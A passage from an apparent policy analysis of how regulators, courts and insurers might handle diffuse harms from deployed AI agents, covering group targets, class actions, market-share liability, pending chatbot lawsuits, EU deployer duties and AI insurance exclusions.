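The regulator could divide the charge by a million, but a café that prevented a failure would then save a tenth of a cent. Smaller groups would work better. For example, the 50 cafés that rent an agent from the same local software firm could share a target for wrong allergy answers, and inspectors could pose as customers to estimate how often the agents give them. The cafés could also press the firm to fix its product, which would be easier together than alone. But the firm has a record of each café's agent, so a regulator might do better to get those records and deal with each café separately. A group target is most useful when nobody can trace the harm to individual members at a reasonable cost.

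### Three AI groups that might qualify

Segerson's 2022 review covers water pollution, fishing, forests and industry, but has no AI examples. Using group targets for AI would therefore be an extrapolation, and probably the first attempt of its kind. The four conditions still help identify where it might be worth trying. The table applies them to three possible groups, each with a harm that is hard to see in any one member's records.

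| | Agents in an online marketplace | Schools in one district | Mortgage lenders in one market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable total | Share of restaurant bookings that turn out to be false | Gap between homework marks and supervised exam marks | Share of applicants whom every lender refuses |
| Boundary | Weak, since the same agents can book through other sites | Weak, since pupils use AI at home | Fairly strong, since lenders need licences |
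| Known membership | Yes, through seller accounts | Yes, through enrolment | Yes, through the licence register |
| Baseline | Has to be collected first | Years of marks, but other things change too | Years of application records |

Suppose 40 software firms sell agents on the marketplace that book restaurant tables, and 3 percent of the bookings are false. A restaurant can't tell which firm's agent is at fault, because the bookings arrive under customers' names. The marketplace could set a target of 2 percent for the 40 firms as a group. Following the Everglades model, it would open individual firms' records only if the group missed the target, which would protect the customers of careful firms from unnecessary scrutiny. To stop firms from meeting the target by discouraging complaints, an inspector could check a random sample of bookings. If the true rate was 3 percent, a sample of 5,000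 would usually give an estimate between about 2.5 and 3.5 percent.

The weakness of this plan is that the marketplace could read the records and charge each firm for its own false bookings, without punishing any firm for a competitor's mistakes. It would have a good reason not to read them if they contained private messages.

In a school district, by contrast, the relevant records are on pupils' own phones and computers. If pupils let chatbots do their homework and learn less as a result, their homework marks should rise relative to their marks in supervised exams. The district could track that gap without reading anyone's conversations, and the gap would reflect the use of downloaded models as well as hosted ones. But a teacher could narrow the gap by marking homework more harshly, and new exams or a change in attendance could widen it. Nobody has an equivalent of the Everglades rainfall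 formula to adjust for these changes.

It is also unclear who should pay. Fining a school would take money from the pupils the rule is meant to help. If the gap for the whole group grew beyond a set amount, the district could instead compare schools and have pupils do more written work in class at the schools where the gap was widest.

Lenders meet the conditions best. Suppose three lenders each refuse 20 percent of applicants. If their decisions were independent, only 0.8 percent of people (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) would be refused by all three. If they all used the same AI model in the same way, the figure would be nearly 20 percent. Each lender's own records would look the same in both cases, so an inspector would have to measure the whole market to see the difference.

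American mortgage lenders already have to report data on most applications, including the applicant's race, sex and income. A regulator would also have to link each person's applications to different lenders, perhaps with help from a credit bureau, which raises privacy concerns. It would need a baseline from before lenders shared models, because some people cannot afford a loan and every careful lender should refuse them. A target set too low would push lenders into making bad loans.

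The lenders would then need to work out how to meet the target. The experiments suggest that talking to each other would help, but competition law limits what rival lenders may agree on. A regulator could avoid some of this difficulty by announcing in advance what it will do if the share of people refused by every lender rises above the baseline. For instance, it could require every lender to have a person or a different model reconsider each refusal.

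Regulators have made similar threats to whole industries, telling firms to reduce pollution voluntarily or face costly rules. Segerson describes theoretical work in which some firms do enough to avert the threat while the others do nothing. One large bank might therefore pay for a second model to review its refusals while its competitors changed nothing. Applicants would still benefit, because anyone the shared model underrated would have at least one lender that might decide differently.

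## Liability, insurance and duties for scattered harms

Group targets suit harms that nobody can trace to one member. When a victim knows which business caused a loss, the usual remedy is to sue it. Lawsuits don't require inspectors or a register of deployers, because victims come forward themselves. They should therefore work with any number of deployments, but most small losses never reach a court.

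### A $200 loss and a $10,000 case

Suppose a travel agency's chatbot tells a customer that she can cancel a hotel booking until Friday. The real deadline was Wednesday, and she loses $200. A lawyer and an expert witness would cost her $10,000. Even if she has an 80 percent chance of winning, suing is worth

0.8 × $200 − $10,000 = −$9,840

If 5,000 customers lost $200 each, the agency would have caused $1 million in losses, but no customer would have a financial reason to sue.

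A cheap tribunal can make small claims practical to pursue. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could claim a bereavement discount after flying. The airline refused to pay, arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity (Lior, *Holding AI Accountable*, 2024). In 2024 an online tribunal in British Columbia, designed for people without lawyers, rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812.

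Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's exact words, but cause is much harder to prove when the same misfortune also happens without AI. In the earlier example, 1.2 million chatbot users a week suffer some misfortune anyway and the AI adds 120,000 cases. The chance that the AI caused any one case is 120,000/1,320,000, or about 9 percent. Civil courts generally ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, so every victim would lose. Pooled reports of harm don't solve this. The FDA makes users of its database accept that a report does not show that a product caused the event, and the law firm Reed Smith recommends this warning to lawyers defending manufacturers.

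The deployer may also be unable to pay. Suppose a café's agent has a 1 percent chance each year of causing an allergic reaction that costs the victim $500,000, and the café has $30,000. The expected harm is $5,000 a year, but the café expects to lose only $300. An owner who considered only the money would turn down a $1,000 safeguard that removed the risk.

### Class actions

In a class action, one set of lawyers sues for everyone with a similar claim, usually in return for a share of the winnings. Suppose such a case costs $2 million to bring, has a 50 percent chance of success and pays the lawyers a quarter of what they win. With N victims who each lost $200, the lawyers will take it only if

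0.5 × 0.25 × $200 × N > $2,000,000, which means N > 80,000

A large provider could easily have harmed that many people, but the travel agency, with 5,000 victims, and the café would both be safe from such a suit.

*Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* (2026) points out that AI can make even large claims uneconomic, because experts may have to take an algorithm apart to show what went wrong. A sound $100,000 claim is worth pursuing if it costs $30,000 to litigate but not if it costs $200,000. Claimants in a class action can share the cost of those experts.

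The members of a class must have enough in common for a court to decide their claims together. In 2011 the US Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue Wal-Mart as a class over pay and promotion, largely because thousands of managers had made the decisions separately. If one algorithm had made those decisions, the women's lawyers could have tested it for bias. Tenants have made a similar argument against landlords who set rents with software from a company called RealPage. They alleged that the landlords were colluding, and the defendants replied that the software only made recommendations. In 2025 more than two dozen landlords agreed to pay over $141 million to settle, without a court finding that they had broken the law.

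Chatbots can make class actions harder. A misleading web page shows every customer the same sentence, but 80,000 customers of a chatbot may have had 80,000 different conversations. Companies can also block class actions by contract. American courts enforce terms that send disputes to private arbitration and bar customers from joining together, and OpenAI's terms for American consumers include both. A café's customer who never accepted those terms would probably not be bound by them.

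A class action could, however, avoid the 9 percent problem. The article describes cases in which statistics can show that a group suffered harm although no member can prove a personal loss. If each of the 1.32 million people had lost $200, a court could order the provider to pay for the 120,000 extra cases, or $24 million in total. Each person would get about $18. The provider would pay for exactly the harm it caused, but most of the money would go to people the AI never harmed. American judges have often been reluctant to use statistics in this way, so the method would probably need legislation.

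### Suits by public authorities

Consumer protection laws in the United States generally let a state attorney general sue over misleading claims and collect a penalty for each violation, without needing 80,000 victims or a share of the winnings. Kentucky, for example, is seeking $2,000 for each wilful violation in a case against a chatbot company. At that rate, the travel agency with 5,000 misled customers could owe $10 million for $1 million of damage, if a court found that it had misled them on purpose. The terms a customer accepts don't stop the state from suing.

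Public lawyers have limited time, so they tend to choose large defendants and obvious wrongs. In one case against a deployer, the student lender Earnest agreed in July 2025 to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle allegations that its automated lending model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. An office that brought ten such cases a year would have little effect on how a million cafés used AI.

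### Placing liability on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the law should generally place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Suppose 10,000 cafés use an agent that sometimes confuses sesame with poppy seeds. The provider could fix the model for $1 million, while paying someone $500 a year at each café to check the agent's answers would cost $5 million a year in total, so the provider should be liable. If the agent was using last year's menu, the café should be liable instead, because the owner could have replaced the menu in ten minutes.

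Provider contracts often leave most of the cost of a model's mistakes with the customer. Business terms for AI models commonly limit what the customer can recover to the fees it paid over the past year. A café that paid $300 in that time and then lost a $50,000 lawsuit because of the model's mistake could recover at most $300 from the provider.

Courts and lawmakers can shift liability up the supply chain, towards the original developer. *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* gives the hypothetical example of a model that Meta releases openly, a healthcare company adapts, a hospital licenses and a doctor uses on a patient who comes to harm. Any of the four could be the defendant. Suing Meta would make class actions easier, since everyone affected would be complaining about the same conduct. But Meta might have had no way to prevent a fault that the healthcare company introduced.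 Cen and colleagues similarly argue that responsibility fragments when many organisations build and deploy a system together. They offer their map of the supply chain partly as a way to find where regulation would work best.

An American court has begun to test whether a software company can be liable for hiring decisions made with its product. Derek Mobley alleges that software from Workday, which many employers use to screen applicants, rejected him because of his age, race and disability. Workday argued that the employers made the decisions. In July 2024 a federal judge in California ruled that the company could be liable as the employers' agent, and in May 2025 she let other applicants over 40 join the age claim. She has not ruled that the software discriminated.

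The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective or caused the harm if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove. The directive covers injury and property damage, so the traveller who lost $200 on a hotel could not claim under it. It also excludes free, open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

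American scholars have proposed comparable changes. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, favours product liability because it focuses on the product's defects. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, would keep negligence as the main rule but borrow the malfunction doctrine from product liability. Under that doctrine, a jury can infer a defect from how a product failed, as when a new car's brakes fail, without identifying the faulty part.

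### Paying by market share

All of these rules require the victim to name at least one company that contributed to the harm. The Supreme Court of California dropped that requirement in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, a case about DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors prescribed between 1941 and 1971 to prevent miscarriage. Some daughters of women who took it, including Judith Sindell, developed cancer or precancerous growths at least ten years later. About 200 companies had made DES from the same formula, and pharmacists had filled prescriptions with whichever brand they had in stock. After so many years, neither Sindell nor the companies could say whose pills her mother had taken, so the trial court had dismissed her case.

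The Supreme Court of California had ruled on a similar case in 1948, when two hunters fired carelessly towards a man and nobody could tell whose shot hit him. It held both liable unless one could prove that he had not caused the injury. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), applying that rule to five drug companies out of 200 seemed unfair to the majority, since perhaps none of the five had made the pills. The majority instead allowed Sindell to sue the makers of a "substantial share" of the DES on the market. Each would pay a part of her damages equal to its market share, unless it could show that it did not make her mother's pills. The ruling sent the case back to the trial court and did not order anyone to pay.

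Suppose 1,000 daughters each have damages of $100,000, and one company sold 30 percent of the pills. The company probably injured about 300 of the daughters, causing $30 million of harm. If it pays 30 percent of every daughter's damages, it also pays $30 million. Its total payments roughly match the harm it caused, although Justice Richardson was right to object in dissent that, in an individual case, a company might pay a woman whom it had most likely not injured.

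Market share liability works only if every company's pills were equally dangerous. Rostron (2004), in *Beyond Market Share Liability*, found that courts had applied this requirement so strictly that the doctrine covered very few products. Reed Smith's *The Continuing Demise of Market Share Liability*, a survey of the states through June 2026, lists cases in which courts rejected it, involving asbestos, cigarettes, vaccines, corn syrup and robocalls. Courts also doubted that plaintiffs could sue companies representing most of a large market in one case. Georgia has banned the doctrine by statute, and Wisconsin's legislature overruled a court that had extended it to lead paint.

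The main recent exception is a pollution case, in which New Hampshire sued Exxon Mobil over MTBE, a petrol additive that had seeped into groundwater. Petrol from many companies had mixed in the same pipelines and tanks, so nobody could trace the additive in a given well to its supplier. A jury put the total damage at about $816 million and Exxon's market share at about 29 percent, so the company had to pay $236 million. The state's highest court upheld the award in 2015. Market-share liability can therefore work for a diffuse harm, but in this case the state had to sue, and its lawyers had to reconstruct who had sold how much.

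Lior argues that the doctrine would suit AI, because a few large companies dominate the industry, their models are similar and some harms will take years to appear. It would also give companies a reason to record where their products go. But similar models can fail at very different rates. Suppose two models each handle a million conversations, and one causes 10 injuries while the other causes 100. If each company paid for half the injuries, the safer one would pay for 55, more than five times as many as it caused. If it halved its own failures, it would prevent 5 injuries but pay for only 2.5 fewer.

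Rostron proposed proportional liability for products that are not identical. For AI, a court could weight each company's market share by its model's failure rate, so that the safer company would pay for 10 of 110 injuries. This would require reliably measuring how often each version of each model fails, and for rare harms that means testing or sampling on a very large scale.

Copies of one open-weight model come closest to the DES cases, since dozens of cloud companies may sell access to the same file. But the victim would already know who made the faulty model, and would need market-share liability only if the maker was bankrupt or beyond the court's reach. With hosted models, the company can usually tell from its logs which model gave an answer. Market-share liability would help mainly where a business switches between several models automatically and keeps no record of which one replied.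 Requiring the business to keep that record would be simpler than dividing liability by market share.

### Where AI cases stand in late 2026

The best-known American lawsuits concern severe harm to chatbot users. According to Moen's *ai chatbot lawsuits* (2026), which tracks the court records, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury by 25 October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) describe the newest cases in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, and Bot Mutiny (2026) covers the Kentucky suit in *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows*.

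| Who sued whom | What they allege | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies and others (October 2024) | The Character.AI app caused her 14-year-old son's death | Most claims survived a motion to dismiss; settled and closed in October 2026 |
| Families in three other suits v. the same company | The chatbots harmed their children | Settled and closed in October 2026 |
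| Kentucky v. the same company and its founders (January 2026) | It marketed the app as safe while exposing children to sexual and self-harm content | No reported ruling |
| Florida v. OpenAI (June 2026) | Misleading safety claims and misuse of children's data | Returned to state court in September |
| Eight more states v. OpenAI (14 October 2026) | Much the same as Florida | No ruling |
| At least 16 suits by individuals v. OpenAI in California | ChatGPT harmed users or their relatives | Many joined in one proceeding; no verdict |

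The ruling in Garcia's case is the most informative. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway held that the app was a product for Garcia's claims about defects in its design, such as a lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The company argued that the constitutional right to free speech barred the claims, but Conway was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech. She also let the claims against Google continue, although Google said it had only invested in the company and provided services, and had not made or distributed the app. Because the parties settled, no jury decided whether the app was defective or how to divide the blame.

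Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. According to Kentucky's earlier complaint, the company's app had more than 20 million monthly users, so even a large audience does not guarantee that a company can pay. Its users' private conversations are now among the assets it could sell. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* reports that attorneys general from 41 states and Washington, D.C., have opposed a sale without safeguards.

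The eight states that sued OpenAI in October (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) mainly allege that it called its products safe without good grounds. Their examples include dangerous medical advice, poor tax advice and encouragement of delusions. The states could win on the safety claims without proving that ChatGPT caused each injury, so such claims are a promising approach to scattered harm. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

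Causation is central to OpenAI's defence in another case, in which a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. The company says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

In most of these cases the same company made the chatbot and ran it for the public, so the courts have not had to decide whether a distant provider or a small deployer is liable. Air Canada's case is a better guide for the café, because the tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whoever had built the chatbot.

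### What deployers must do themselves

Legislators can also impose duties on deployers before anything goes wrong. The EU's AI Act requires a business that uses a high-risk system, such as one that ranks job applicants, to:

- follow the provider's instructions
- give oversight to a person with the training and authority to overrule the system
- check that the data it feeds in suit the purpose
- watch for problems, and stop using the system and tell the provider if it appears dangerous
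- keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

These duties also help courts divide the blame. An applicant who sues can ask for the logs, and a deployer that ignored the instructions will find it hard to blame the provider. The duties don't start until December 2027, and they won't apply to the café's owner unless the café also uses AI to choose its staff.

Nobody can yet measure compliance with these rules, but New York City's experience is discouraging. Since July 2023, employers there that rely on software to screen applicants have had to publish a yearly bias audit and notify candidates. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for a 2024 study and found 18 audits and 13 notices. The rest may not have broken the law, because an employer can decide that its software does not influence decisions enough to count. The city's enforcement was also weak. In December 2025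 the state comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found 17 possible ones in the same group. A firm with ten staff is unlikely to do better than large employers with legal departments.

Human oversight also takes a lot of time to do properly. If someone at a small firm spends five minutes checking each of the AI's judgments on 2,000 applications a year, that takes 167 hours, or about a month of full-time work. At 30 seconds each it takes 17 hours, but the reviewer will probably approve nearly everything. Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded in 2022 that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. Record-keeping is the easiest duty to simplify for small firms, because the provider could store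 the logs automatically.

### Insurance as a form of inspection

A café that can't afford a lawsuit can buy insurance. The insurer then pays the victim even if the café couldn't, and has a financial reason to care how the café behaves. In 1866, when boilers in American factories often exploded, the Hartford Steam Boiler company began combining insurance with inspections because preventing an explosion was cheaper than paying for one. More recently, after heavy losses from ransomware, insurers began to refuse cyberattack cover to firms without a second login step.

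Insurers can use prices to encourage some precautions without visiting each business. Suppose a café's agent has a one in 2,000 chance each year of causing a $100,000 claim. The expected cost is $50 a year, and the insurer might charge $70. If an agent that a laboratory had tested for allergen mistakes carried half the risk, the insurer could charge $45. The policy could also require the agent to tell customers to confirm allergen information with staff, and the insurer could refuse to pay if the owner had switched that message off.

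The café would almost never see a claim, but an insurer with 100,000 such cafés would see about 50 a year. The insurer would also know how many cafés used each AI agent, a figure that public databases of AI incidents lack. It could therefore compare the agents' claim rates and raise premiums for every café using an agent with a high rate.

It is uncertain how much insurers would do to reduce risk. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in 2022 that insurers often do little, since good data are expensive and competitors can copy what one insurer learns. Lior lists other drawbacks of insurance, including moral hazard (people take less care once insured) and adverse selection (those most likely to claim are the most eager to buy). A $70 premium would not cover an hour of an inspector's time, so any checking would have to be automated.

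Many insurers have moved to avoid AI risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general business liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion for several kinds of professional cover. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks, although AIG said it had no plans at the time to use the exclusion. A café owner who renewed a policy without reading the new wording might not discover that the policy excluded the agent's advice until a customer had an allergic reaction.

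Other companies sell the cover that these exclusions remove. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, began offering policies that pay when an AI tool performs much worse than it did in an initial assessment. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, links insurance for AI agents to an audit against its own safety standard. These products suit software firms and larger businesses better than cafés. A booking company that supplies 3,000 cafés could buy one policy for all of them, and the insurer would have to test only one agent.

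Insurers worry most about correlated failure. If 10,000 insured cafés each paid $70, the insurer would collect $700,000 a year and expect five claims totaling $500,000. If a faulty update to a shared model produced 500 claims in one month, the insurer would owe $50 million, more than 70 years of premiums. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that the industry could absorb a $400 million loss at one company, but not a single AI provider's mistake that caused thousands of losses at once.

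Insurers can respond by capping their total payout for one event, which leaves some victims without compensation, or by limiting how many of their customers depend on the same model. To apply that limit, an insurer would have to ask every café which model its agent uses. Few owners know, so the software firms that sell the agents would have to disclose it.
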